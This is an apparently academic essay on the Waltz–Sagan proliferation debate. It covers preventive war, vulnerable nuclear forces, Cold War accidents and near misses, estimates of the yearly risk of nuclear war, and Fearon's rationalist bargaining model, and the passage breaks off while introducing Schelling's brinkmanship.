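In 1969 the superpowers' roles reversed, and the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China, practising bombing runs against mock nuclear facilities. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political authority, did not approve the attack, in part because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

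Sagan treats both episodes as examples of officers favouring an attack and civilians doubting it. The episodes also support Waltz, because fear of how another nuclear power would respond helped prevent both attacks. But that power was a third party each time, not China. China had no bomb in the first episode, and in the second its small arsenal may not have been enough on its own to dissuade the Soviet Union.

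In Pakistan, for example, soldiers made the final decision. The military-controlled government went to war with India in September 1965 to try to take Kashmir before India completed an expected build-up of its forces. Yet three years earlier, President Ayub Khan, himself a soldier, had rejected senior officers' calls to attack while India was fighting China. Neither country had nuclear weapons at the time, so these decisions are weak evidence of how officers would behave if they feared nuclear retaliation.

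### Why a military may leave its weapons exposed

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons are easy to protect. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, explains that optimists consider a force survivable if potential attackers think it is.

Sagan doubted that officers would give much priority to protecting nuclear weapons from attack. Concrete shelters and missile-carrying trains cost money that a military would rather spend on missiles and aircraft, so an arsenal can grow without becoming safer. Protecting weapons may also require new missions and new units, which established units resist. Officers who expect to strike first, or to launch as soon as they receive a warning, may see no need for weapons that can survive an attack. A military that favours preventive war may therefore leave its weapons exposed, which gives a frightened rival a reason to attack first.

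Sagan's first example in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* is the American bomber force of the mid-1950s. Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers to bases on the edge of the Soviet Union in a crisis. The plan followed routines from the Second World War, when the air force had not faced air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. By then, however, a surprise Soviet attack could destroy the bases SAC planned to use. Air force regulations made the danger worse by requiring SAC to concentrate facilities at each base, which saved money on utilities, pipelines and roads. This is a clear case of goal displacement, because the way the air force saved money weakened the bombers' ability to retaliate.

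Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the problem. SAC officers resisted their study because they feared it would lead to wider interference in their operations, embarrass the air force before Congress and lower morale. SAC changed its plans only after the analysts bypassed these officers and briefed senior air force leaders. The new plan was to base the bombers in the United States and refuel them in flight.

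Submarines with ballistic missiles became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, but the navy's leaders had not wanted them. Eisenhower was cutting the defence budget in the early 1950s, and senior naval officers feared missiles would take money from traditional programmes. They insisted SAC should pay for any missiles based at sea. Submariners were unenthusiastic too, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. Supporters of the new missile, Polaris, had to turn to a civilian group, the Killian Committee, for an endorsement.

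The air force was also slow to develop land-based intercontinental missiles, although it had no doubt that its job was to bomb distant targets. Its officers were devoted to piloted bombers. As late as 1956, LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the weapons the air force needed, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The programme received adequate funding only after the Killian Committee called for it and civilian officials threatened to create a separate agency to oversee it.

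China took longer. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. It deployed mobile and concealed intermediate-range missiles in 1980, intercontinental missiles in 1981 and submarine missiles in 1982 and 1983. A lack of danger cannot explain the delay, because Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969 and Moscow then made nuclear threats. American intelligence agencies predicted in 1970 that China would have intercontinental missiles by 1975.

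Technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution account for some of the delay, but Sagan also attributes some of it to the military. The officers in charge of China's missiles kept asking for more but did not press for measures to protect the ones they had. They successfully hid missiles in caves and under camouflage only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report on deception in 1975. The army's influence also gave land-based missiles priority over submarine missiles.

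No country attacked China in those years. Waltz could say that he predicted this, because a few missiles that an attacker might miss are enough for deterrence. But China's force remained vulnerable for more than fifteen years, which does not fit his claim that invulnerability is easy to achieve. The Soviet preparations of 1969 also suggest that Moscow did not regard China's weapons as safe from attack.

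### How routines give weapons away

Routines can also expose a force that seems secure. In 1962 the Soviet leadership badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews built as they did at home. They arranged the air-defence missiles in a Star of David pattern and left slash marks on the missile pads. American analysts knew these patterns from the Soviet Union and identified the sites.

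Soviet crews made a similar mistake with their "secret" missile silos at home. They put three security fences around each one to protect the warheads from theft and sabotage, and built approach roads with wide curves for the long missile transporters. This solved the crews' immediate problems, but the fences and roads helped American photo-interpreters find the silos, which made an American attack easier.

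The most striking case involved missile submarines, which experts usually regard as the hardest nuclear weapons to find. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy communicated with its submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. It left many messages unencrypted because it assumed American spies could not reach such protected waters. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The crew of an American submarine, the USS *Halibut*, found the cable easily and tapped it. According to Sagan, the United States learned when and where the Soviet submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and was able to keep an attack submarine behind each of them.

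The Soviet General Staff kept using the cable until an American spy revealed the operation to Moscow. Sagan connects this with how seldom members of organizations review a practice that seems to be working. They tend to learn from failures, but a nuclear force might be destroyed the first time it fails.

In June 1967, the way Egypt operated its conventional air force left it vulnerable to a surprise attack. Egypt had more than twice as many bombers, fighter-bombers and interceptors as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of the Egyptian air force was a deterrent to war. But when the crisis came, the air force parked most of its planes side by side in tight rows. This helped it prepare a first strike of its own but left the planes easier to destroy. Its pilots flew defensive patrols at dawn, when they thought an attack was most likely, and routinely landed at 7:30.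 The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7:45, while the aircraft were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast. They destroyed nearly the whole force within hours.

This case supports Sagan's claim that the number of weapons a state has is a poor guide to whether they would survive. It is less useful for predicting a nuclear attack, because Israel could tolerate missing some aircraft, whereas an attacker that misses a few nuclear weapons may lose several cities. The tapped cable did not make the Soviet Union defenceless either, because its submarines in the Pacific were only part of its arsenal. The United States would also have had to destroy its land-based missiles.

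New nuclear states may have less protection of this kind. If a country has only one type of weapon and a handful of hiding places, a single leak could leave almost its whole arsenal vulnerable. In the early 1990s, North Korea failed to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon reactor because its storage sites copied Soviet ones so closely that American intelligence agencies recognized them immediately. Even so, a rival would need to be very confident that it had found every weapon before it attacked.

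### Civilian control as the safeguard

In Sagan's American examples, civilians overruled the officers who wanted preventive war, and the American and Chinese forces eventually became survivable. A defender of Waltz can argue that organizations only delayed the right result in these cases.

But Sagan expected strong civilian control to restrain officers, and American history is consistent with this. Civilians outside each service had to intervene before its leaders changed course on the bombers, Polaris and the intercontinental missile. The eventual success of these programmes is therefore weak evidence that a military would have made the same changes on its own.

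The same cases also suggest that a military with competing factions might correct some mistakes sooner than a united one, a possibility Sagan gives less attention. RAND's analysts succeeded because they bypassed SAC officers and persuaded senior air force leaders, and people inside the navy took Polaris to the Killian Committee. The internal rivalries that Sagan considered dangerous gave critics someone to appeal to.

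Civilians are not always more cautious than officers. During Truman's presidency the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, all called for preventive war. The officials who approached Moscow about attacking China were civilians too. Civilian control usually helps, probably because civilian leaders have more reason than officers to think about allies, voters and the aftermath of a war. For it to help, they also have to know what their officers are planning.

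In 1986 the Indian army began a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the border with Pakistan. Sagan argued in 2001 that the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed it to provoke Pakistan, so that India would have an excuse to destroy the Pakistani nuclear programme. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi may not have known about the plan, despite India's long tradition of strict civilian control. Sagan's evidence includes the account of one of Sundarji's military associates and the memoirs of Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who wrote that Gandhi was unaware of it. The traditional explanation is that Pakistan misread an ordinary exercise. Gandhi did consider an attack in January 1987, but a defence ministry adviser argued against it and prevailed.

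Sagan expected many future nuclear states to have weaker safeguards than India or the United States. Some have military governments, and in others civilians hold office but officers strongly influence policy. Leaders who fear a coup may promote officers for personal loyalty instead of competence, so an army under firm government control can still manage nuclear weapons badly. Sagan thought outside efforts to improve civil-military relations would probably work best "where they are least needed".

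If civilian control makes the difference, Sagan has described a condition under which Waltz's theory holds, rather than refuting it. Trachtenberg made this complaint in The National Interest. Sagan would still disagree with Waltz about how many states will meet that condition, and about whether they will meet it before a rival exploits their mistakes.

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* offers one reason to think competition will correct such mistakes. He wrote that his theory did not require states to be rational, because states copy successful ones, and those that fail to do so "fall by the wayside". Sagan accepted this weaker assumption and agreed that many nuclear states might behave sensibly. But he pointed out that for a nuclear state, falling by the wayside means using its weapons. Other governments might learn from the disaster, but only after it had killed people.

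Knopf argues that a theory can be usually right and still be a bad guide to policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars. Scholars tend to judge a theory by how often its predictions are correct, but a government could accept that Waltz predicts the behaviour of most nuclear states better than Sagan does and still have good reason to oppose proliferation.

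## Accidents, false alarms and what a record without nuclear war proves

Stable deterrence also requires that nobody fires a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, and Waltz and Sagan disagree most sharply about this. Waltz thought the danger was temporary. In a passage Sagan quotes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz wrote that every nuclear country goes through a period when its forces are crude, and that all of them had so far kept control. Relations between the nuclear powers were at their worst in those years, so he saw no reason to expect newcomers to have more trouble. Sagan thought accidents come from the structure and politics of the organizations that run the weapons, and would continue after the equipment improved.

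An accident is an unintended event involving a weapon, such as a bomber crash or a launch that nobody ordered. In a false alarm, a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Neither is in itself a nuclear war, which *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. The paper counts an accidental explosion only if it leads to such an attack. According to Bennett's *Historical Case Study*, the United States has had 36 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, most of them aircraft crashes, and none caused a nuclear explosion.

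An accident can start a war only if it looks like an attack and a government or commander responds with nuclear weapons before discovering the mistake. Most of Sagan's evidence is about how often accidents happen and how easily they could look like attacks. Waltz relied mainly on leaders to respond carefully.

### Why Perrow expected accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems, such as nuclear power plants, petrochemical works and oil tankers, will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

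These systems have two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that their parts affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to understand. For example, a leaking pipe might drip onto the wiring of a gauge elsewhere in a plant, so that the operators see a normal reading while the pressure rises. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack to stop a failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable mistake can usually wait a few days to be fixed. In a system with both properties, an unexpected failure can spread before anyone understands it.

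Engineers usually protect dangerous systems with backups. The chapter *Complexity, Control and Sociological Models* in *Behind Human Error* explains that backups make a system relatively safe from the failure of any single part. Serious accidents then tend to come from several small failures that combine in a way nobody planned for.

Sagan argued that large nuclear arsenals are complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, because they must be able to retaliate promptly. Deterrence requires both prompt retaliation and the prevention of accidental launches, and these requirements conflict. Baum and colleagues note that keeping weapons on high alert is widely believed to discourage an enemy from attacking, but also makes an accidental launch more likely. The coupling tightens in a crisis because, Bennett writes, commanders have less time and fewer safeguards and are more ready to believe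 that a warning is real.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. Some leaders of an organization may put safety first while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own careers. After an accident, senior officials have good reason to blame a junior operator, because this clears them of responsibility and firing someone is usually cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. The organization then lacks the information it needs to prevent the next accident.

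### The high-reliability school

Other researchers have studied organizations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, for example, studied the flight decks of aircraft carriers. This work became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices that the school credits:

- leaders who give safety a high priority and say so consistently;
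- several independent channels for communicating and making decisions;
- authority for the people closest to a danger to respond to it;
- continuous training and a strong safety culture;
- learning from accidents, near misses and imagined failures.

Sagan doubted that these practices would make a nuclear arsenal safe. He thought the politics of blame would limit learning, and that a strong culture could lead members to protect the organization's reputation, dismiss critics and cover up mistakes. He also argued that redundancy makes a system harder to understand, and that backups can all fail from the same cause.

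A shared cause can make simultaneous failures much more common. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one day in 10,000. Now suppose a power cut also disables both on one day in 1,000. Both are then out of action about eleven times as often, and adding more sensors on the same power supply would barely help. Something similar happened in 1965, when a power failure in the northeastern United States produced two faulty "bomb alarms", warnings from sensors meant to detect nuclear explosions.

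According to Sagan, organizations often add backups anyway, because they need to appear to be doing something after an accident and because a new safety system can bring a unit more money and independence.

The high-reliability findings may also not carry over to nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier's crew lands aircraft constantly and can learn from many small mistakes, but no warning crew has ever practised on a real nuclear attack. However, the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* says that nuclear command systems have been highly reliable and safe in the past, and warns that complicated software could change this.

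Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow did not say how long an inevitable accident would take, so a safe decade is only weak evidence against his theory. A high-reliability theorist can explain a disaster by saying the organization failed to follow the recommended practices. Near-accidents are more informative, because they show which safeguards failed and which held.

### Three incidents in October 1962

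Sagan's best-known cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. Early in the crisis, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then fired the tenth over the Pacific, in a test it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. Each step followed a plan, but the steps were dangerous in combination, as Perrow's theory would predict.

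At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously violated the safety rules by altering their launch arrangements so that they could fire Minuteman missiles on their own authority. During the investigation that followed, someone changed the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. The officers wanted to be able to launch immediately, and to do so they removed a safeguard against unauthorized use. There is no sign that they intended to start a war.

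On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Its officers learned that the report was false only when no explosion came. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and the control room had mistaken it for a real one.

Waltz could point out that nobody retaliated, but the only check that worked was waiting to see whether the bomb went off. The United States could wait because one missile aimed at Tampa could not destroy its ability to retaliate. If the tape had simulated a massive strike on American bombers and missiles, waiting would have seemed much more dangerous. This supports Waltz's condition that a force should not depend on firing early to survive.

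Sagan writes that the military did not change the relevant procedures after these incidents, because higher authorities either did not hear of the problems or did not recognize them. American commands repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. In 1979, someone again mistakenly fed a tape simulating a missile attack into the American warning system.

### The bomber over Thule

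Around 1960 the United States built radars at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to launch its bombers if they warned of an attack. If SAC lost contact with Thule, it would not know whether the equipment had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed bomb alarms there. SAC wanted a source of information that it controlled, so it also kept a B-52 circling over the base to see whether an attack had begun.

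The bomber was part of SAC's airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear weapons. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that it might crash and set off a nuclear explosion. If that had happened, the bomb alarms would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack, so a backup meant to prevent a mistaken war could have caused one.

A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. A high-reliability theorist could credit the bombs' safety devices. SAC's worry about losing contact with the early-warning radars was also reasonable, because communications with them had failed in 1961. But an unarmed aircraft could have kept the same watch. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert in 1968, but SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

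### Waltz's reply, and a Soviet submarine

Waltz replied that accidents have not led to war because fear makes leaders check before they act. A leader who knows that a mistaken launch could destroy their own country has strong reason to doubt a warning, look for other explanations and wait.

Kennedy's conduct in 1962 fits this. He and his advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October, a missile shot one down and killed the pilot, but Kennedy held back. Hellman suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Kennedy may have realized that killing Soviet soldiers would put Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, under the same pressure to escalate.

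But Kennedy could not check everything. On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and each pilot could have decided alone whether to fire. The U-2 got away before the fighters met any Soviet aircraft.

Also on 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. A second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Scouras writes in *Framing the Questions* that Soviet procedures required three officers to agree before a launch. But Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which Arkhipov helped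 calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to firing.

If the more alarming account is true, Waltz's reply has a gap. Fear of starting a nuclear war restrains an officer less when he is under attack, cannot reach his superiors and thinks the war has already started. The requirement for several officers to agree, the kind of redundancy that the high-reliability school recommends, may have mattered more than fear.

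### Accidents in newer nuclear states

Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than the superpowers did, partly because some would have cruder weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors examined the design of Iraq's unfinished bomb and found that it contained so much uranium that it would always have been close to going off. One inspector said a rifle bullet might set it off. States that develop weapons in secret also face less outside scrutiny, and they cannot run the full-scale tests that help engineers make a design safe.

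The distance between rivals also affects how long they have to check a warning. In the early Cold War, the superpowers had hours to decide whether a report of approaching bombers was true. Missiles cut this to about 30 minutes in the 1960s, and submarines near the coasts cut it to less than 10 in the 1970s. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have had very little time from the start.

A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack may give subordinates permission to fire. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorized officers of Iraq's Special Security Organization to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They could treat the loss of all contact with the capital as evidence of such a strike. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and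 Israel asked Washington whether it was nuclear. Basra is far from Baghdad, so the explosion did not meet Saddam's condition, but it shows that even well-equipped observers can be unsure whether an explosion is nuclear.

Political turmoil can also lead officials to take risks. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. Sagan writes that Nie understood the danger but wanted a dramatic success to protect the weapons programme from radicals.

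Sagan admitted that new nuclear states had not yet had a catastrophic accident. He thought most of these dangers would remain dormant as long as states did not deploy fully assembled weapons. He wanted the United States and Russia to copy the newer states by keeping very small arsenals, storing weapon components away from missiles and aircraft, and putting civilians in charge of the warheads. He partly agreed with Waltz here, who thought small arsenals were easier to control. But a state with unassembled weapons may rush to assemble them in a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous.

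On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed near the town of Mian Channu in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, the Indian air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

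Waltz's supporters can point out that Pakistan did not strike back when an Indian missile landed on its territory. For Sagan's side, the case shows that India's control over its missiles failed, that the government took two days to explain in public, and that the air force ended the matter by punishing three individuals. The case is a weak test of restraint because it involved a single missile in a calm period. Pakistani officers would have found it harder to wait during a crisis with India.

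### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. Hellman compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, with tails for peace and heads for nuclear war. A long run of tails suggests that heads is unlikely, but it is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

Suppose that the risk *p* is the same every year and that the years are independent. The probability of 77 years without nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

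*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038.

At 95 percent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.8 percent. If the risk were higher, a run this long without nuclear war would happen less than one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true risk is below that level.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 85 years |
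|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 1% | 46% | 57% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.03% | more than 99.9% |

The last column uses 85 years because Hellman takes that as the life expectancy of a child born today. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, a nuclear war would be more likely than not in that child's lifetime, yet the chance of no nuclear war since 1949 would still have been nearly even.

Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows that the record settles little. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, as an optimist might hold, or 1 percent. The record is about twice as probable if the risk is 0.1 percent (93 percent against 46), so this person should now put the probability of the optimistic view at about two-thirds. In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) applied the theorem to evidence about crises,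 accidents and conventional wars. He concluded that the expected probability of a nuclear war over the 66 years he studied was more than 50 percent, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1 percent a year.

The assumption of constant risk is crude. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. Waltz could add that leaders learn, and that the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up after 1962, made later crises safer. There is also a selection effect. A large enough nuclear war might have left few people to do the calculation, so those who do it are more likely to be looking at a record without one, whatever the risk was.

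Scouras points out that any constant yearly risk above zero makes nuclear war almost certain given enough time. This is the reasoning behind Krepon's remark on Arms Control Wonk that Sagan has to be right only once. But the same reasoning applies to a yearly risk of one in a million, so it cannot settle whether more nuclear states are dangerous, which depends on the size of the risk.

### Nine states and 36 pairs

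The number of possible nuclear rivalries grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine states make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair has a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one war is then

1 − 0.999³⁶ ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percent a year. A risk that looks small for each pair becomes a total close to the limit that the 77-year record allows. That record also covers many years with fewer pairs, so it is weaker evidence about a world with 36.

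However, the pairs are not equally dangerous. Almost all the risk comes from a few hostile pairs, not from pairs like Britain and France. If five pairs each had a risk of 0.1 percent and the rest had none, the total would be about 0.5 percent. Waltz wrote that the number of nuclear states peaked at ten after the Soviet Union broke up, fell to seven and later rose to nine, so the number of pairs went from 45 to 21 to 36. If the risk depended only on the number of pairs, the danger of nuclear war would have more than halved when some of the Soviet successor states gave up their weapons, which is hard to believe.

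The pairs are also not independent, which can make nuclear war rarer but much worse. A war between two states could draw in their allies, so several pairs might go to war in the same year. If all 36 pairs always went to war together, the chance of any war would be only 0.1 percent, but that war would involve every nuclear state.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, political scientists who favoured selective proliferation, rejected the premise that each new pair of nuclear-armed states adds risk. As Sagan quotes them, the chance of a conflict between two states becoming nuclear "decreases to zero when all nations are nuclear armed". If the risk for each pair were zero, the number of pairs would not matter, but we cannot tell from 77 years without nuclear war whether the risk is zero or 0.1 percent.

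### What near misses can add

Near misses are useful because they show how far a chain of events went before it stopped. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft came down. Concorde tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Someone studying these earlier failures could have seen the danger before the first fatal crash.

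This method is harder to apply to nuclear war. A National Academies study noted that conventional risk analysis must deal with limited direct evidence and with intelligent adversaries who adapt. Governments might also become more careful after a near miss.

Hellman estimated the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, to the nearest factor of ten. He thought 10 percent was too high because 66 years had passed without such a war, and 0.1 percent too low because the world could then probably carry on as it is for about 1,000 years without one. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he expected at least one of them to end in nuclear war.

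This lower limit depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than one in 100. If each of 15 such crises carried a risk of one in three, a nuclear war would be almost certain. At one in 100, the chance would be about 14 percent, and Hellman's reason for rejecting a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would be much weaker.

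Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not estimate how close each came because experts disagree. Some think many of the incidents came very close, while others think none since the Second World War did.

Both sides can also cite a long list of near misses, Sagan as evidence that dangerous incidents are common and Waltz as evidence that leaders or safeguards stopped every one. If all 60 incidents had carried the same independent risk of war, the absence of war would imply, at 95 percent confidence, a risk of at most about 5 percent per incident. For a list of 13, the limit would be about 21 percent. Discovering more near misses therefore lowers the estimated danger of each one, although the total risk may be just as high as before.

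The known cases are also a biased sample. Bennett explains that most are American because the United States has declassified more documents than any other country, and that people involved in near misses often have reasons to hide them. Much less is known about incidents in China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. These countries include the newer nuclear states whose behaviour Waltz and Sagan were trying to predict, and several have less warning time and weaker detection systems than the superpowers had.

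## Why rational actors may fight and weak organizations may cope

Waltz and Sagan both linked rational conduct with peace. Waltz thought states would be sensible enough to avoid nuclear war, while Sagan feared that their organizations would stop them from acting sensibly. Other scholars have questioned that link. The political scientist James Fearon explained how two fully rational states could still go to war, and Jordan Seng and David Karl argued that a country with a small, simple nuclear force might control it well.

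### The bargain both sides should prefer

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war and argued that many standard explanations leave it unsolved. Waltz had written in 1959 that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon agreed that the lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but they are also free to settle and avoid the losses of war.

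Fearon's own example used a prize of $100 and even odds, but his formula also works when one side is stronger. Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. The value of war is then

- for A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- for B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A prefers any division that gives it more than 50. B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range.

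The range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If war cost each side 100, A would expect −40 from fighting and B −60, and each would rather give up the whole territory than fight. This is Waltz's argument in bargaining terms. But it does not determine which division the two states will choose, and each still wants the larger share.

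Fearon's result depends on three conditions. The odds of victory must have a true value, even if nobody knows it exactly. The rulers must not enjoy gambling with their countries, and Fearon thought Hitler was a possible exception. And the states must be able to divide the prize, or at least compensate the loser. A throne is hard to divide, and a dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But Mafia dons have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without going to war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a problem of commitment. Two states could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might then go to war anyway.

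### Secrets and bluffs

Private information can hide the bargaining range. If B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.3, B expects 60 from war while A still expects 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if one side knows something the other does not. If the two sides' analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts, the cause is bounded rationality, which belongs to Sagan's side of the debate.

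States can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose A does not know how much war would hurt B. There is a 40 percent chance that it would cost B 10, in which case B will accept 30, and a 60 percent chance that it would cost B 30, in which case B will accept 10. A can demand 70 and be sure of peace. If it demands 90, B gives way 60 percent of the time and fights otherwise, so A expects

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

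A does better by demanding 90 and running a 40 percent risk of war. Neither A nor B has made a mistake in its reasoning.

If A asked how much war would hurt B, B would claim to be ready to fight whether or not it was, so A would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders had little reason to believe him, since Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

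Secrecy can also hide real strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. It could not correct Russia's mistake by explaining the plan, because that would have made the plan less likely to work.

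To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would not dare, such as mobilizing its army. These signals can make war more likely.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals nearly always keep secrets from each other, but most of them are at peace. On this view, whether a particular rivalry leads to war is a matter of chance, like a coin toss.

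### Promises that neither side can rely on

War can happen even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A now expects 65 from a surprise attack and B expects 45. Those add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both sides enough to keep them from attacking. Both would prefer a peaceful split to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon thought first-strike advantages were seldom this large, even in 1914, and that they usually make war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range.

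As Fearon notes, Powell disputed Schelling's idea that mutual fear of a surprise attack could drive rational rivals into a war that neither wants.

Knopf gives a different reason why a rational state might strike first. Waltz wrote that the advantage of going first is insignificant "if the cost of gaining it is half a dozen cities". Knopf replied that a leader who expects an attack may have to choose between losing six cities and losing twelve. If the state is sure to lose six cities by striking first, and would lose twelve by waiting only if the enemy attacks, then it loses fewer cities on average by striking first once the leader thinks an attack is more than 50 percent likely. Second-strike capability therefore reduces the temptation to strike first but does not always remove it.

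Preventive war is also a commitment problem in Fearon's account. Suppose that the disputed territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and that a war now would decide who gets both. A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year but will be 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it expects

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

If B waits, A can give it at most the full 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A can then demand everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 to B, and B attacks.

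Both sides would do better than by fighting if A promised B 100 this year and 40 next year, and honored it. A would be left with 60, while a war this year is worth only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to it. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is strong.

The American officers whom Sagan studied favoured preventive war largely because they thought a later war was inevitable. B does not expect to be attacked, but fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. Waltz could answer that nuclear weapons remove the temptation to attack early. If war would cost B 100 instead of 10, attacking now is worth only 40, and waiting is better. But A can impose that cost only once it has the weapons.

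### Raising the risk on purpose

A threat to start a nuclear war over a distant city is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling proposed that a state instead threaten something short of war that might still lead to it. It can put its forces on alert or send ships to confront the enemy's, knowing that neither government fully controls what happens next. This is brinkmanship, in which each side deliberately raises a shared risk, hoping the other will back down.

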